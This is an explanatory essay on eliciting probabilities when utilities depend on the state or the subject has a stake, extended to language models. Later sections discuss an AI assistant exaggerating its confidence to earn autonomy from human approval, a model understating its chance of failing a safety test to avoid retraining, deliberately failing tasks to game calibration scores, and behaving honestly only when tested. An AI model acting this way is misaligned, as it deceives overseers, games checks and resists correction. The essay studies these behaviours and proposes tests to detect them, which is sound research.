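It is often easy to tell whether utility depends on the event. The color of a ball drawn from an urn doesn't change how much anyone needs money, which is one reason experiments with urns are convenient. But experimenters often ask about illnesses, elections or share prices, which may well change what money is worth to people.

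### Asking about a different world

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane also proved that an experimenter can recover the forecaster's credence with a hypothetical gamble in which a random device determines both the prize and the state. For example, a coin toss might decide tomorrow's weather, with heads bringing rain. The forecaster chooses between receiving £10 if it rains and receiving £10 if it stays dry. The chance of rain is the same under both options, so her feelings about the weather itself don't affect her choice. If the prize is worth twice as much to her in the rain, she prefers to receive it then.

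If the coin is biased and lands heads a third of the time, she is indifferent, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. The experimenter learns from her indifference that *k*₁ is twice *k*₀. Her ordinary matching probability of 2/3 corresponds to odds of 2 to 1. Dividing those odds by 2 gives even odds, or a credence of 0.5.

Karni and colleagues had proposed something similar in 1983, using the preferences a person would have if the states had specified probabilities. But no experimenter can make the weather depend on a coin flip. The forecaster has to say what she would choose in a situation she will never face, and the experimenter can't pay her according to her answer.

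In two 1999 papers, one written with Jean-Yves Jaffray, Karni tried to keep real incentives. One approach assumes that utility is bounded and uses larger and larger payments. If the bounds are the same in all weather, the difference in utility between winning a fortune and losing one is nearly the same on wet and dry days, even if the value of £10 differs between them. But this method recovers the credence only as the payments grow without limit, so the experimenter needs an enormous budget or, again, hypothetical choices. Jaffray and Karni's other approach assumes that the state matters to the person only because they have payments tied to it that the experimenter can't see. The experimenter first works out those payments and then elicits the credence in the usual way. Tsakas objects that this takes a lot of data and doesn't cover people who care about the state for its own sake.

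The economist Robin Hanson tried to recover only the information behind a forecaster's credence, not the credence itself. In his method, people play an insurance game before they receive any relevant information. He designed the game so that, in equilibrium, they afterwards treat lottery tickets as if the tickets were equally valuable in every state and everyone had started from the same known probability. Suppose that probability is 0.5 for rain, and the forecaster then sees charts that are twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. A proper scoring rule that pays in lottery tickets would then elicit 2/3.

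This is enough for a station that wants to know what her charts imply, but it isn't her credence if she privately started from a probability other than 0.5. The method also has to begin before she sees the charts. With a language model, an experimenter can leave the charts out of the first prompt but can't remove the information about the weather already in the model's weights.

An experimenter may only need to know whether a report is too high or too low. Tsakas proposes a test for this that requires some way of making the event more likely, such as a donation to a candidate's campaign. After a supporter reports her probability that the candidate will win, she chooses between two coin tosses. One gives her both the prize and the donation on heads and neither on tails. The other gives her only the prize on heads and only the donation on tails. If the donation raises her credence in a win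 by *d*, the first toss is better for her by *d*(*k*₁ − *k*₀)/2. She should choose it exactly when the prize is worth more to her after a win, which is also when her report is too high. The experimenter doesn't need to know *d*, but the test can't be used for events that nobody can influence.

### Betting on something she doesn't care about

Tsakas's later method elicits the credence itself. In his example, Guillain-Barré syndrome has left a man paralysed, and an experimenter wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered. Suppose she would value it three times as much, and her credence in recovery is 0.2. An ordinary list of bets and lotteries would put her credence at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.43.

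The experimenter now adds a proxy, an event that is related to the husband's recovery but that his wife doesn't care about once she knows whether he has recovered. In this example, the proxy is whether he received a new drug in a trial. He doesn't know he is in the trial. His wife knows that he had a 50% chance of receiving the drug and otherwise got a placebo, but she doesn't know which he received. Suppose she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.6.

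The experimenter gives her two lists. In one, she chooses between a bet that he got the drug and a lottery, and both pay only if he recovers. She switches at her credence that he got the drug, given that he recovers:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 3/4.

In the other list, both options pay only if he remains paralysed, and she switches at

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3.

Within each list, she can be paid in only one state of his health. The value of money to her in that state multiplies the value of both options, so it cancels out when she compares them.

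Let *R* be her overall credence in his recovery, before she knows what he received. Her credence that he got the drug has to average out to the 50% she was told, so

(3/4)*R* + (1/3)(1 − *R*) = 1/2,

which gives *R* = 0.4. Her credence that he recovers on the placebo is then (1/4 × 0.4)/(1/2) = 0.2, the number the experimenter wanted.

The method makes three assumptions of its own. The first is that she doesn't care which treatment he received once she knows how he is, which would be false if the drug had unpleasant side effects. The second is that she believes his chance of receiving the drug is 50%. The third is that she thinks the drug makes a difference. If she didn't, both lists would give 1/2 and the equation would hold for every *R*.

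A drug with a weak effect isn't much better. If she thought it would raise his chance only from 0.20 to 0.22, her answers would be about 0.524 and 0.494. An error of 0.01 in the second would give the experimenter a negative value for *R*. Tsakas compares proxies to instrumental variables. Economists use these to study the effect of one thing on another, and choose a variable that influences the second only through the first. They have the same trouble when that influence is weak.

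### Whether bets reveal beliefs

In *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) argues that any complete solution to the problem needs preferences that extend beyond choices. For example, when a coin decides the weather, the forecaster may well prefer £10 with rain to £10 with a dry day, but she can never choose between them.

The wife's choices in Tsakas's method don't reveal her credence by themselves, so the method isn't a counterexample, even though an experimenter could really offer her both lists. If the value of money can depend on the drug as well as on her husband's health, we can still trade off credences against values, as in the table of three credences. The assumption that she doesn't care about the drug rules this out. Tsakas accepts that he has replaced one assumption with another and argues that the new one is much easier to defend. The proxy method isn't a solution if a solution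 has to rely on choices alone, but an experimenter who wants a usable number can reasonably be satisfied with it.

*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) disputes the common view that the problem is equally bad for every theory of belief, and argues that it may be solvable even when the person can't influence the event.

Tsakas assumes that the wife has an actual belief, whether or not her choices reveal it. An economist who treats credences only as a summary of choices could deny this. Her choices fit a credence of 0.43 in her husband's recovery if she values money equally either way, and a credence of 0.2 if she values it more after a recovery. The economist would say that neither description is more correct. This view is harder to accept for a person, who has thoughts about her husband's health besides her bets, than for a language model, which may have no such thoughts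 behind its choices.

### What a prize could be worth to a model

If the payoff is stated in points, an experimenter can make the equal-value assumption true of a model that follows instructions by telling it to maximise its expected points. Real donations are more likely to violate this assumption. Suppose the question is whether there will be a malaria outbreak in some region next year, and the prize is £1,000 for a malaria charity. If the money would save three times as many lives during an outbreak, a model that cared about saving lives should value it three times as much then. If the model's credence in an outbreak were 0.1, its matching probability would be 0.25. Choosing a charity whose work doesn't depend on the outbreak would avoid this.

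Training can produce the same distortion in a model that values nothing. Suppose a developer rewards a model with the quadratic score for the probability of a disease, but doubles the score when the patient has the disease because those cases seem more important. The average reward is highest when the model reports 2*p*/(2*p* + 1 − *p*), so training favours a report of 0.18 when the true chance is 0.1. As with the square-root reward, we can use the developer's formula to correct the report.

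If a model has no preference about a stated prize, *k*₁ and *k*₀ have no values in the equation, and something other than a preference for the prize must determine the number the model reports.

An experimenter could put the question about the coin to a model. The choice would be hypothetical, which is a weakness with people, but the patient in a prompt is already fictional, so the experimenter can easily let a coin decide whether he has the disease. It is just as easy to add a proxy, such as a test result. Suppose the prompt says that 30% of patients test positive, and the model's choices imply that the chance of a positive result is 0.9 with the disease and 0.2 without it. The model's credence in the disease should then be (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.14. However, models' probabilities are often inconsistent with one another, so this figure might have little to do with the estimate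 that guides the model's other choices.

### Recovering a model's error costs

Training might also make a model reluctant to miss a disease. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to measure such priorities in medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and crying infants. They asked a model for the probability that the patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked for a diagnosis, allowing the model to defer. They then calculated which weights on avoiding a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral would best explain the model's decisions, given its stated probabilities.

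Without deferral, this reverses the calculation for Alice's umbrella, where the losses from the two errors set the threshold for acting. A model that diagnoses a disease whenever its probability is above 0.25 acts as if missing the disease were three times as bad as a false alarm. Like economists who study noisy choices, Yamin and colleagues allowed for some randomness around the threshold. They could recover only the ratios between losses, because doubling every loss doesn't change which action is best.

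The recovered costs matched 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. The costs the models said they would use matched only 24% to 58%, so a model's stated priorities were a poor guide to its decisions.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The recovered cost ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, though they often stopped short or went too far. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning and in 25% for GPT-5 with very little. These results are more mixed than Sun and colleagues' summary that the models reverted to their own preferences. Adding a probability to the prompt, without mentioning costs, also changed the recovered costs and made the models less inclined to defer. So the models partly kept their own costs when given the user's, but those costs also changed with the prompt.

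Newer models often do better. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,248 variations of cases in which they had to decide whether to send a patient to an emergency department. The researchers told the models in ordinary language how much worse one error was than the other, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned first followed the stated ratios closely over most of this range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their decisions in the right direction but not as far, and GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted theirs without reasoning.

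When they weren't told how bad each error was, all the models in that study treated a missed emergency as worse than an unnecessary referral, by amounts that varied with the model and how much it reasoned. But ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly built on GPT-5-mini, seems to have treated unnecessary referrals as worse. In an earlier test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, it sent only 48% of emergencies to hospital, along with about 10% of the other cases. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of this to a preference against unnecessary referrals. That preference can't explain everything, because GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed the service to catch more emergencies with the same number of false alarms. The service's instructions are secret, so we can't tell whether this preference came from training or from a prompt.

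All these estimates of how heavily the model weights each error assume that its stated probability is its belief. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever it reports a probability above 0.25. It may weight a missed disease three times as heavily as a false alarm. Or it may weight the two errors equally but understate its belief, reporting 25% when the estimate behind its decisions is 50%. Both explanations predict the same decisions, because tripling the weight on a missed disease has the same effect as tripling the stated odds.

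Yamin and colleagues found that random errors that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. But random errors partly cancel out, whereas always understating the odds by a factor of three would change the recovered ratio by the same factor. Smolin and Wilder, who infer a hidden belief from a model's behaviour instead of asking for it, also have to make assumptions about how beliefs lead to actions, such as that a higher belief makes the model more likely to act.

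Stating the payoffs can also change the probability that a small model reports. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models the same evidence with and without payoffs. Without written reasoning, the payoffs shifted the stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 after allowing for random variation. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions also contradicted the probability in the same answer. Training the models to keep their original estimates reduced the shift to between 0.02 and 0.12. Before such training, it isn't clear that these models have a single belief that can be separated from a single set of payoffs.

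### Why an error cost isn't the value of a prize

Each recovered cost applies to an action in a particular state, such as saying "no" when the patient has the disease, whereas *k*₁ and *k*₀ are the values of a prize in each state. A model may be very reluctant to miss a disease without valuing £10 more highly when the patient has it.

Suppose such a model chooses between a bet that pays £10 if the patient has the disease and a lottery for £10. Neither option diagnoses or treats anyone, so how bad a missed disease would be gives the model no reason to prefer either. If the model values £10 equally in both states, its matching probability is its credence. An experimenter who recovered an error ratio of 10 to 1 and mistook it for the ratio of *k*₁ to *k*₀ would wrongly adjust an accurate 0.5 to 0.09.

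The error costs can still affect a report if the model treats it like a diagnosis. The model might avoid low probabilities because a doctor could read them as reassurance. Suppose it gives itself a penalty of 2(1 − *r*)² if the patient has the disease and *r*² if not. With a credence of 0.5 and no prize, its best report is 2/3, the same as if it valued a prize twice as much when the patient has the disease. But this penalty depends on the report, so it gives the model a stake in what it says without changing what the prize is worth.

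Changing the size of the prize could separate the two. Suppose we add a quadratic score worth *K* in both states. At a credence of 0.5, the model's best report becomes (*K* + 2)/(2*K* + 3), which is 0.6 when *K* is 1 and about 0.52 when *K* is 10, because a larger prize outweighs the penalty. If there were no penalty and the prize were worth twice as much when the patient has the disease, the best report would stay at 2/3 for a prize of any size. But it would also stay at 2/3 if the penalty affected the model's report and the prize didn't, so the experimenter would first have to show that the prize has an effect.

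## Having no stake in the event

Elicitation methods assume that the subject has no stake in the event or in the report. A forecaster who owns an umbrella shop has a stake in the event, because she earns more when it rains, whatever number she gives. A model that avoids low probabilities because a doctor might find them reassuring, by contrast, has a stake in its report.

### A stake in the event

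Suppose the forecaster's shop makes £3 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. She has no other money, and her credence in rain is 0.5. An experimenter elicits her matching probability for a £1 prize. If she values every pound equally, the prize is worth the same to her whether or not it rains, and she reports 0.5.

Now suppose her utility is the square root of her money. If it rains, the prize takes her from £3 to £4, which adds 2 − 1.73 = 0.27 to her utility. If it stays dry, the prize takes her from nothing to £1, which adds 1. With these values, the last section's formula gives a report of

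(0.5 × 0.27) / (0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.21.

Here, an extra pound matters less to her when it rains only because she has more money then. In the taxi example, rain changed how she valued money itself. Paying her in chances of winning a prize doesn't help in either case.

Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler (1988) called the absence of outside interests in the event the no-stake condition. Their paper, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012), shows that a person's stake in an event can influence the probabilities an experimenter elicits with lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes.

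If the experimenter pays in money, the effect of the stake combines with the ordinary effect of risk aversion. Armantier and Treich (2010) proved in *Eliciting Beliefs* that under any proper scoring rule, a risk-averse person lowers her report of an event if she will get a bonus when it happens. The table shows the best reports under the quadratic rule for someone with square-root utility and no other money.

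| Credence | No bonus | Bonus of half the top payment | Bonus of twice the top payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

A stake can make a report more accurate. At a credence of 0.1, risk aversion alone raises the report to 0.17, and the smaller bonus brings it most of the way back to 0.1.

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in 2009 with 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. The students considered 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with chances from 3% to 90%. For each event, they chose a pair of payments from a table based on the quadratic rule. The top payment was 4,000 CFA francs, which was about $9, or roughly a tenth of a new graduate's monthly salary. One group also received 2,000 francs if the event happened, and another received 8,000.

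The bonuses lowered the students' reports for more likely events, and the larger bonus lowered them more. Reports for the least likely events changed little. Theory predicted that with the smaller bonus, reports would be too high for chances below 25% and too low for chances above it, and that with the larger bonus they would always be too low. The reports moved in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted.

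### Hedging with a second bet

People can also create a stake in the event by betting on it. Suppose the station pays the forecaster by the quadratic rule with a top payment of £10, and a bookmaker offers even odds on rain. If she reports her credence of 0.7 and doesn't bet, she gets £9.10 if it rains and £5.10 if it stays dry. If she reports 0.5 and bets £2 on rain, she gets £9.50 or £5.50, which is 40p more either way.

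The same switch gains her 40p if she is already betting, as long as she can bet another £2. Both the report and the bet move money between wet and dry days, and at even odds the bet is cheaper unless her report is 0.5. Armantier and Treich prove that anyone who bets some but not all of her money should report 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the profit on each pound of a winning bet. Her report then depends on the bookmaker's odds and not on her credence. Someone who values every pound equally bets all she can on a favourable bet, so she has no reason to misreport.

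In two more groups, the students could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event. A winning bet returned double the stake in one group and four times the stake in the other, so the theory predicted that students would report 0.5 and 0.25, respectively, for every event. Their reports varied less with the event's chance than those of the group that couldn't bet, but they weren't constant. In the group with the fourfold return, reports changed from too high to too low at a chance slightly above 40%, not at 25%. The students tended to bet heavily on likely events and understate the chances of those events, using the scoring rule as insurance in case the bet lost. But they also bet on unlikely events and held money back on likely ones, which the theory doesn't explain.

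Experiments on games often create the same opportunity to hedge by paying people both for their moves and for predicting the other player's. Blanco and colleagues (2010) compared this arrangement with one that removes the opportunity. Armantier and Treich report that many subjects distorted both their predictions and their moves when the opportunity was strong and easy to see. One remedy is to pay for either the game or the prediction, chosen at random, so that one payment can't insure the other. Another is to have each subject play against one partner and predict the moves of a second. Neither remedy helps with the umbrella shop, because the experimenter doesn't control what it pays the forecaster.

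### Stakes the experimenter can't see

An experimenter who knew about the shop and the forecaster's utility function could correct her report of 0.21 to 0.5. Outside the laboratory, experimenters often know neither. An economist forecasting a recession may own shares, and someone forecasting a flood may own a house by the river. In prediction markets that use a market scoring rule, every forecaster has a stake by design. Each receives a score for her own forecast and pays the previous forecaster's score, so her income depends on the event before she chooses a number.

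The problem becomes extreme when people can trade freely. Suppose anyone can buy or sell, for 40p, a contract that pays £1 if it rains. A risk-averse forecaster with a credence of 0.7 buys contracts, and each one makes her richer if it rains and poorer if it doesn't, so the next is worth less to her. If she can afford to, she keeps buying until one more contract is worth 40p to her. Her matching probability for a small extra prize is then 0.4, as is that of every other risk-averse trader who has finished trading, whatever their credences. Kadane and Winkler found particularly extreme results in an example with a market in equilibrium.

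In 1995, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved a general impossibility result about methods that rely on a person's marginal rates of substitution, the rates at which she would give up a little money in one state for a little more in another. As Armantier and Treich summarise it, no such method can recover her credence without bias if the experimenter can't observe her stakes, even if the experimenter knows her utility function and runs several experiments.

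More questions may not help. Suppose the forecaster's utility from £*x* is −e^(−*x*), her credence in rain is 0.5, and her shop makes 69p when it rains. With this utility function, an extra 69p halves the value of any further payment. She therefore makes the same choice between any two bets as someone with a credence of 1/3 and no shop.

Jaffray and Karni's two methods from the last section use very large payments, or work out the hidden income before eliciting the credence. With square-root utility, large prizes do drown out the £3 from the shop:

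| Prize | Report at a credence of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| £1 | 0.21 |
| £13 | 0.39 |
| £97 | 0.46 |

An experimenter who knew that the forecaster had square-root utility and no other income could also work out both the £3 and the credence of 0.5 from the first two reports. With the utility function −e^(−*x*), the forecaster would give the same report for every prize. That function violates Jaffray and Karni's condition that utility be bounded, because it falls without limit as losses grow.

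De Finetti and Savage recommended small sums to limit the effect of risk aversion, but small sums do not reduce a hidden stake. Larger payments can also bias reports. When Armantier and Treich multiplied the payments by ten, the students' reports moved further towards 0.5. When the payments were only hypothetical, the reports were less biased but noisier. They suggest that experimenters who would rather have noise than bias might prefer not to pay for accuracy.

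### A stake in the report

Suppose the forecaster values every pound equally but viewers complain when she gives a low chance of rain. We can represent this as a bonus of λ*r* on top of her quadratic score. The part of her expected payoff that depends on her report is now

−(*r* − *p*)² + λ*r*.

The slope is −2(*r* − *p*) + λ, which is zero at *r* = *p* + λ/2. If λ is 0.1 and her credence is 0.7, she reports 0.75. Unlike the shop's income, the bonus depends on the number she gives.

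The station could subtract λ/2 from her reports if it knew λ and none of them had reached the limit of 1. It could also pay her more for accuracy. Multiplying the quadratic score by *K* reduces the exaggeration to λ/(2*K*), so at *K* = 10 she would report 0.705.

### Questions about the subject's own choices

Experimenters often ask people how confident they are in their own answers, and people can control whether those answers are right. In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) ask when an experimenter can pay for an honest report of confidence without giving the subject a reason to answer the original problem badly. They assume the experimenter pays for either the problem or the report, chosen at random, which removes the incentive to hedge between the two.

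Suppose a quiz question has four possible answers. A student gives the best one a 0.4 chance of being right and knows that another is wrong. The experimenter then elicits her confidence in the answer she chose. Her chances of winning the confidence prize are:

| Method | Best answer, confidence 0.4 | Wrong answer, confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Binarized scoring rule | 76% | 100% |
| Matching probability with a random draw | 58% | 50% |

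Under the binarized rule, the student does better on the confidence question by failing the quiz on purpose. She will do so if the reward for a correct answer is too small to outweigh that gain. Damani and colleagues avoided the same problem in training by combining the squared penalty with a full point for a correct answer. The random-draw method needs no such adjustment, because its chance of paying out always rises with the student's confidence. Both methods elicit a credence in rain equally well, but only the random-draw method encourages the student to give her best answer whatever the size of the prizes.

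Some questions distort choices under any payment scheme. Suppose a quiz asks the same four-option question four times, and the experimenter asks the student how likely she is to get at least one right. The student can guarantee exactly one correct answer by choosing a different option each time. If she thinks her best guess has a 40% chance of being right, repeating it raises her expected score from 1 to 1.6 but lowers her chance of getting any right to 40%. Pęski and Stewart prove that no payment for this kind of question can both elicit an honest report and leave the student's incentives in the quiz unchanged for every belief she might hold.

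An experimenter can always ask instead about expected regret, which is how much more the student would have earned, on average, by making the choice that turned out best. The earnings from that best choice don't depend on what she chose, so she minimises her expected regret by maximising her expected earnings.

Pęski and Stewart argue that the incentives in many published studies of confidence distort choices. In an influential experiment on gender and competition by Niederle and Vesterlund (2007), subjects did arithmetic and earned a bonus for guessing their rank in a group of four. Someone who expected to do poorly could deliberately come last and then guess that rank to earn the bonus. Subjects may not have done this, but the experimenter couldn't truthfully tell them that they would earn the most by treating each task separately.

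### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can influence an event through the people who read it. Suppose a famous analyst reports a probability *r* that a bank will fail, and depositors respond by withdrawing their money, so the probability of failure becomes 0.1 + 0.8*r*. Only a report of 0.5 equals the resulting probability of failure.

| Report | Resulting chance of failure | Expected quadratic score |
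|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The analyst does best by making either the bank's failure or its survival more predictable, and both of her best reports are inaccurate. It also isn't clear what an honest report would be until she has chosen one, because her credence that the bank will fail depends on what she will publish.

A report can also influence which event the experimenter observes. Suppose a doctor asks a forecaster for the chance that each of two treatments will work, gives the patient the treatment with the higher forecast, and scores only that forecast. Her credences are 0.5 for treatment A and 0.1 for treatment B. If she is honest, the doctor uses A, and her expected score is 0.75. If she reports 0 for A, the doctor uses B, and her expected score is 0.91, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's outcome.

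*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy by Yiling Chen and colleagues (2014), in which the doctor gives every treatment some chance of being used and divides the score by that chance. If the doctor uses treatment B one time in ten, the forecast for B gets ten times the usual score when he does. Each forecast then counts equally on average, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice. But the doctor must sometimes give a patient the treatment that looks worse.

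### Confidence that earns autonomy

Lovén and colleagues study AI systems whose stated confidence determines whether they may act without human approval. For example, a coding assistant might state the probability that a code change will work, and the software might apply the change without review if that probability is at least 0.9. In their model, the assistant's payoff is a score for accurate confidence plus a bonus when it acts on its own.

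Suppose the bonus is worth 0.04 on the scale of the quadratic score. Exaggerating to 0.9 lowers the assistant's expected score by (0.9 − *p*)², which is less than the bonus when *p* is above 0.7. The assistant reports 0.9 for every change with a credence between 0.7 and 0.9, and its true credence for the rest. The developer can't recover the original credences by subtraction, as the station could with its forecaster, because many credences produce the same report.

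The developer may still get the decisions he wants. If he wants to accept every change with at least a 0.7 chance of working, a threshold of 0.9 lets through exactly those changes. Lovén and colleagues prove that he can do this whenever the bonus is small enough, here at most (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. With a larger bonus, the assistant would claim certainty about some changes below 0.7, and no threshold could keep them all out. So a gate that works well for controlling a system can be a poor way to learn its credences.

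Their trilemma is that a system can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without approval if its confidence in some of the most useful actions is below the threshold for acting alone. When the best change has a 0.6 chance of working and the threshold is higher, the assistant can report 0.6 and wait for approval, report a higher number and go ahead, or choose a safer but less useful change. This follows almost directly from having a threshold, and would be true even of a system with no interest in autonomy. The bonus matters because it makes exaggerating more attractive than waiting.

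Exaggeration can take many reports to detect. By the bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 600 reports of the same probability are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.1 with at most a 5% chance of either kind of error, and about 2,400 are enough for an exaggeration of 0.05.

Two remedies have been proposed. The developer can make the system hand uncertain tasks to a competent person or a better model, and block any departure from this rule. Alternatively, the developer can train a separate critic only for accuracy and have it report the confidence. The critic needs as much knowledge as the acting system, and small errors near the threshold can let through changes that should have been stopped. If the two share weights, training one could also affect the other.

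### Stakes a language model could have

Unlike the assumption that a prize has equal value in both states, the no-stake assumption only rules out some preferences and doesn't require the agent to have any. A thermostat therefore satisfies it, as would a language model without preferences, but such a model would also have no reason to want the score.

A model with preferences might care whether it succeeds. If it wanted a high calibration score more than it wanted to write working code, it could write code certain to fail and report zero confidence in it. Pęski and Stewart's results suggest eliciting its confidence with a random draw, or asking how much worse its solution is likely to be than the best one. Both methods assume that the model wants the prize, as they do with people.

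Forecasts about a model's replacement could involve both kinds of stake. Suppose an experimenter offers a model a prize for forecasting whether its developer will replace it this year, and the model can enjoy the prize only while in service. The prize would be worth nothing to the model after a replacement, so its best report is a probability of 0, however likely it thinks replacement is. A donation to charity would avoid this problem if the model valued the donation equally whether or not it was replaced.

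A model's desire to stay in service wouldn't by itself distort its forecast, just as hating rain doesn't distort a weather forecaster's report. But the model would have a stake in what it reports if it expected the developer to act on the forecast. For example, a model asked how likely it is to fail a safety test might give a low number to avoid being retrained.

Whether a model could have a stake in an event such as its own replacement depends partly on which entity has the preferences. An instance that lasts for one conversation needn't care what later happens to the weights. On the model-persona view, a mind spans every conversation in which a model adopts the same persona. Such a mind would have more to lose, because replacing the model could end it.

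### A stake or a trained habit

A model may report too much confidence because it wants something that a high report would bring, or because training rewarded confident answers. Lovén and colleagues say explicitly that they are modelling the second possibility. They claim that training with a bonus for autonomy favours exaggerated reports, not that a system privately knows its chance of success and chooses to exaggerate.

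They also ran an experiment in 540 configurations using best-of-N selection, in which a program generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. They say the results strongly confirmed their five hypotheses and held up in two more families of open models. Best-of-N selection can favour exaggerated confidence even if the model has no preferences, so the results are evidence about the effect of the reward, not about the model's motives.

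The difference matters when a developer tries to correct the reports. If training left a model overconfident by a steady 0.1, the developer can measure this in tests and subtract it. But a model that exaggerates to gain autonomy may report honestly in a test where nothing depends on its answer, then exaggerate when the answer determines what it is allowed to do.

An experimenter could test whether a model has a stake in the event by keeping the task fixed and changing the consequences of the report. If the report changes too, the model may have a stake, or training may have taught it to find the threshold in a prompt and give a report that meets it.

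| Change to the prompt | The model wants autonomy | Training taught it to sound confident | Training taught it to clear thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | exaggerates to 0.9 if the gain is worth it | no change | exaggerates to 0.9 |
| The model will act alone whatever it reports | stops exaggerating | still exaggerates | may still exaggerate |
| Only reports below 0.3 bring autonomy | reports too low | still reports too high | depends on the thresholds used in training |
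| Giving up points brings autonomy, and the report has no effect | gives up some points | no reason to give up points | no reason to give up points |

The last test is the most informative, because a habit of reporting high numbers can't explain why a model would give up points for autonomy. It still needs a control in which the same points can be exchanged for something the model has no apparent reason to want, such as a different font. Without that control, the model could just be treating the offer as a hint about what the experimenter expects. The prompts also shouldn't tell the model to seek autonomy, since a model following that instruction would act as if it had a stake.

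Comparing a model before and after training on a reward for autonomy would show whether the training caused the exaggeration, but not whether it produced a habit or a desire, since the same reward could produce either. To investigate that, a researcher with access to the activations could look for a representation of what the report will lead to and, without changing the prompt, alter it to indicate that nothing depends on the report. If the model then stopped exaggerating, the expected consequence would be part of the cause. A model that had learned a rule for clearing thresholds might also stop, so the researcher would also need to check whether the same representation guides the model's other choices about autonomy.

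## Testing reported beliefs without assuming a utility function

An experimenter can vary the consequences of a report and see whether the model's answer changes, but she can't list everything a model might want. With people, she usually assumes that they prefer more money to less. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues argue that it is hard to justify assuming a particular utility function for a language model, and hard to offer it credible incentives in a simulation. They instead ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. They then check whether any set of preferences could lead someone who believed the stated probabilities to make those decisions.

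### Allowing for noisy choices

This check needs some limit on how people choose, because someone who chose without regard to their beliefs could make any decision at all. Expected utility theory sets a strict limit, under which a doctor always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Yamin and colleagues use a looser one that economists call perturbed utility maximization. The agent chooses a probability *q*ₐ for each action *a* so as to maximise

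Σₐ *q*ₐ*U*(*a*) − *C*(*q*),

where *U*(*a*) is the expected utility of the action given her credence, and *C* is a cost that depends only on the probabilities she chooses. The cost is strictly convex, meaning that a mixture of two sets of probabilities costs less than the average of their two costs.

Different cost functions describe different kinds of noise. If *C*(*q*) is Σₐ *q*ₐ ln *q*ₐ, the choice probabilities follow the softmax formula, which also turns logits into token probabilities. Suppose a doctor must either diagnose a disease or rule it out, and diagnosing it is better by 1 unit of utility. The doctor would then diagnose it 73% of the time. Another cost function describes an agent who is reluctant to depart from a default policy, and developers often include a penalty of this kind in post-training.

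The utility function can take any form, as long as it depends only on the action and on whether the patient has the disease. Without this restriction, we could explain any set of decisions with a utility function that favors diagnosing exactly the patients the model diagnosed, so we could infer nothing about the model's beliefs from its decisions.

### Decisions that add information

If an agent has the same credence that two patients have a disease, she is equally likely to make any given decision for both, and any difference between her decisions is due to chance. So if her reports match her credences, her decisions shouldn't help predict who has the disease among patients with the same reported probability. Yamin and colleagues call a report that meets this condition sufficient. They prove that it also holds for people who distort probabilities or weigh losses more heavily than gains,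 so those attitudes to risk can't explain a failure.

A report isn't sufficient if, for example, a model gives each of 200 patients a probability of 0.3 but makes different decisions about them.

| Decision | Number of patients | Number with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the disease | 100 | 50 |
| Rule it out | 100 | 10 |

Of the 200 patients, 60 have the disease, so the report of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated. An agent who believed that every patient had a 0.3 chance of having the disease might still diagnose half of them at random, but she couldn't pick out the half with five times as many cases. The model's decisions must therefore reflect information missing from its reports. If we predict the disease from the report alone, the average squared error is 0.21. If we also use the decision, we can predict 0.5 for one group and 0.1 for the other, which lowers the error by 19%, to 0.17.

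Recalibrating the reports wouldn't help, because all 200 patients would still have the same number. Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the reports in their own data with a standard method that never reverses the order of two reports, and the decisions still added information. The method can also give the same number to patients whose original reports differed, which may be why the decisions often added more information after recalibration.

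A model can fail in this way without hiding anything. If we asked one doctor for the probability and another for the decision, the decision would usually contain information that the probability didn't, even if both doctors were honest, because each would have noticed different things. A model that reasons afresh in each conversation could produce the same pattern, as could one that rounds its reports.

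### Decisions that move the wrong way

A sufficient report might still have no influence on decisions. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that decisions shift in a consistent direction as the report rises. Let *d*ₐ be the utility of action *a* when the patient has the disease minus its utility when the patient doesn't. The condition is that

Σₐ *q*ₐ*d*ₐ

never falls as the reported probability rises.

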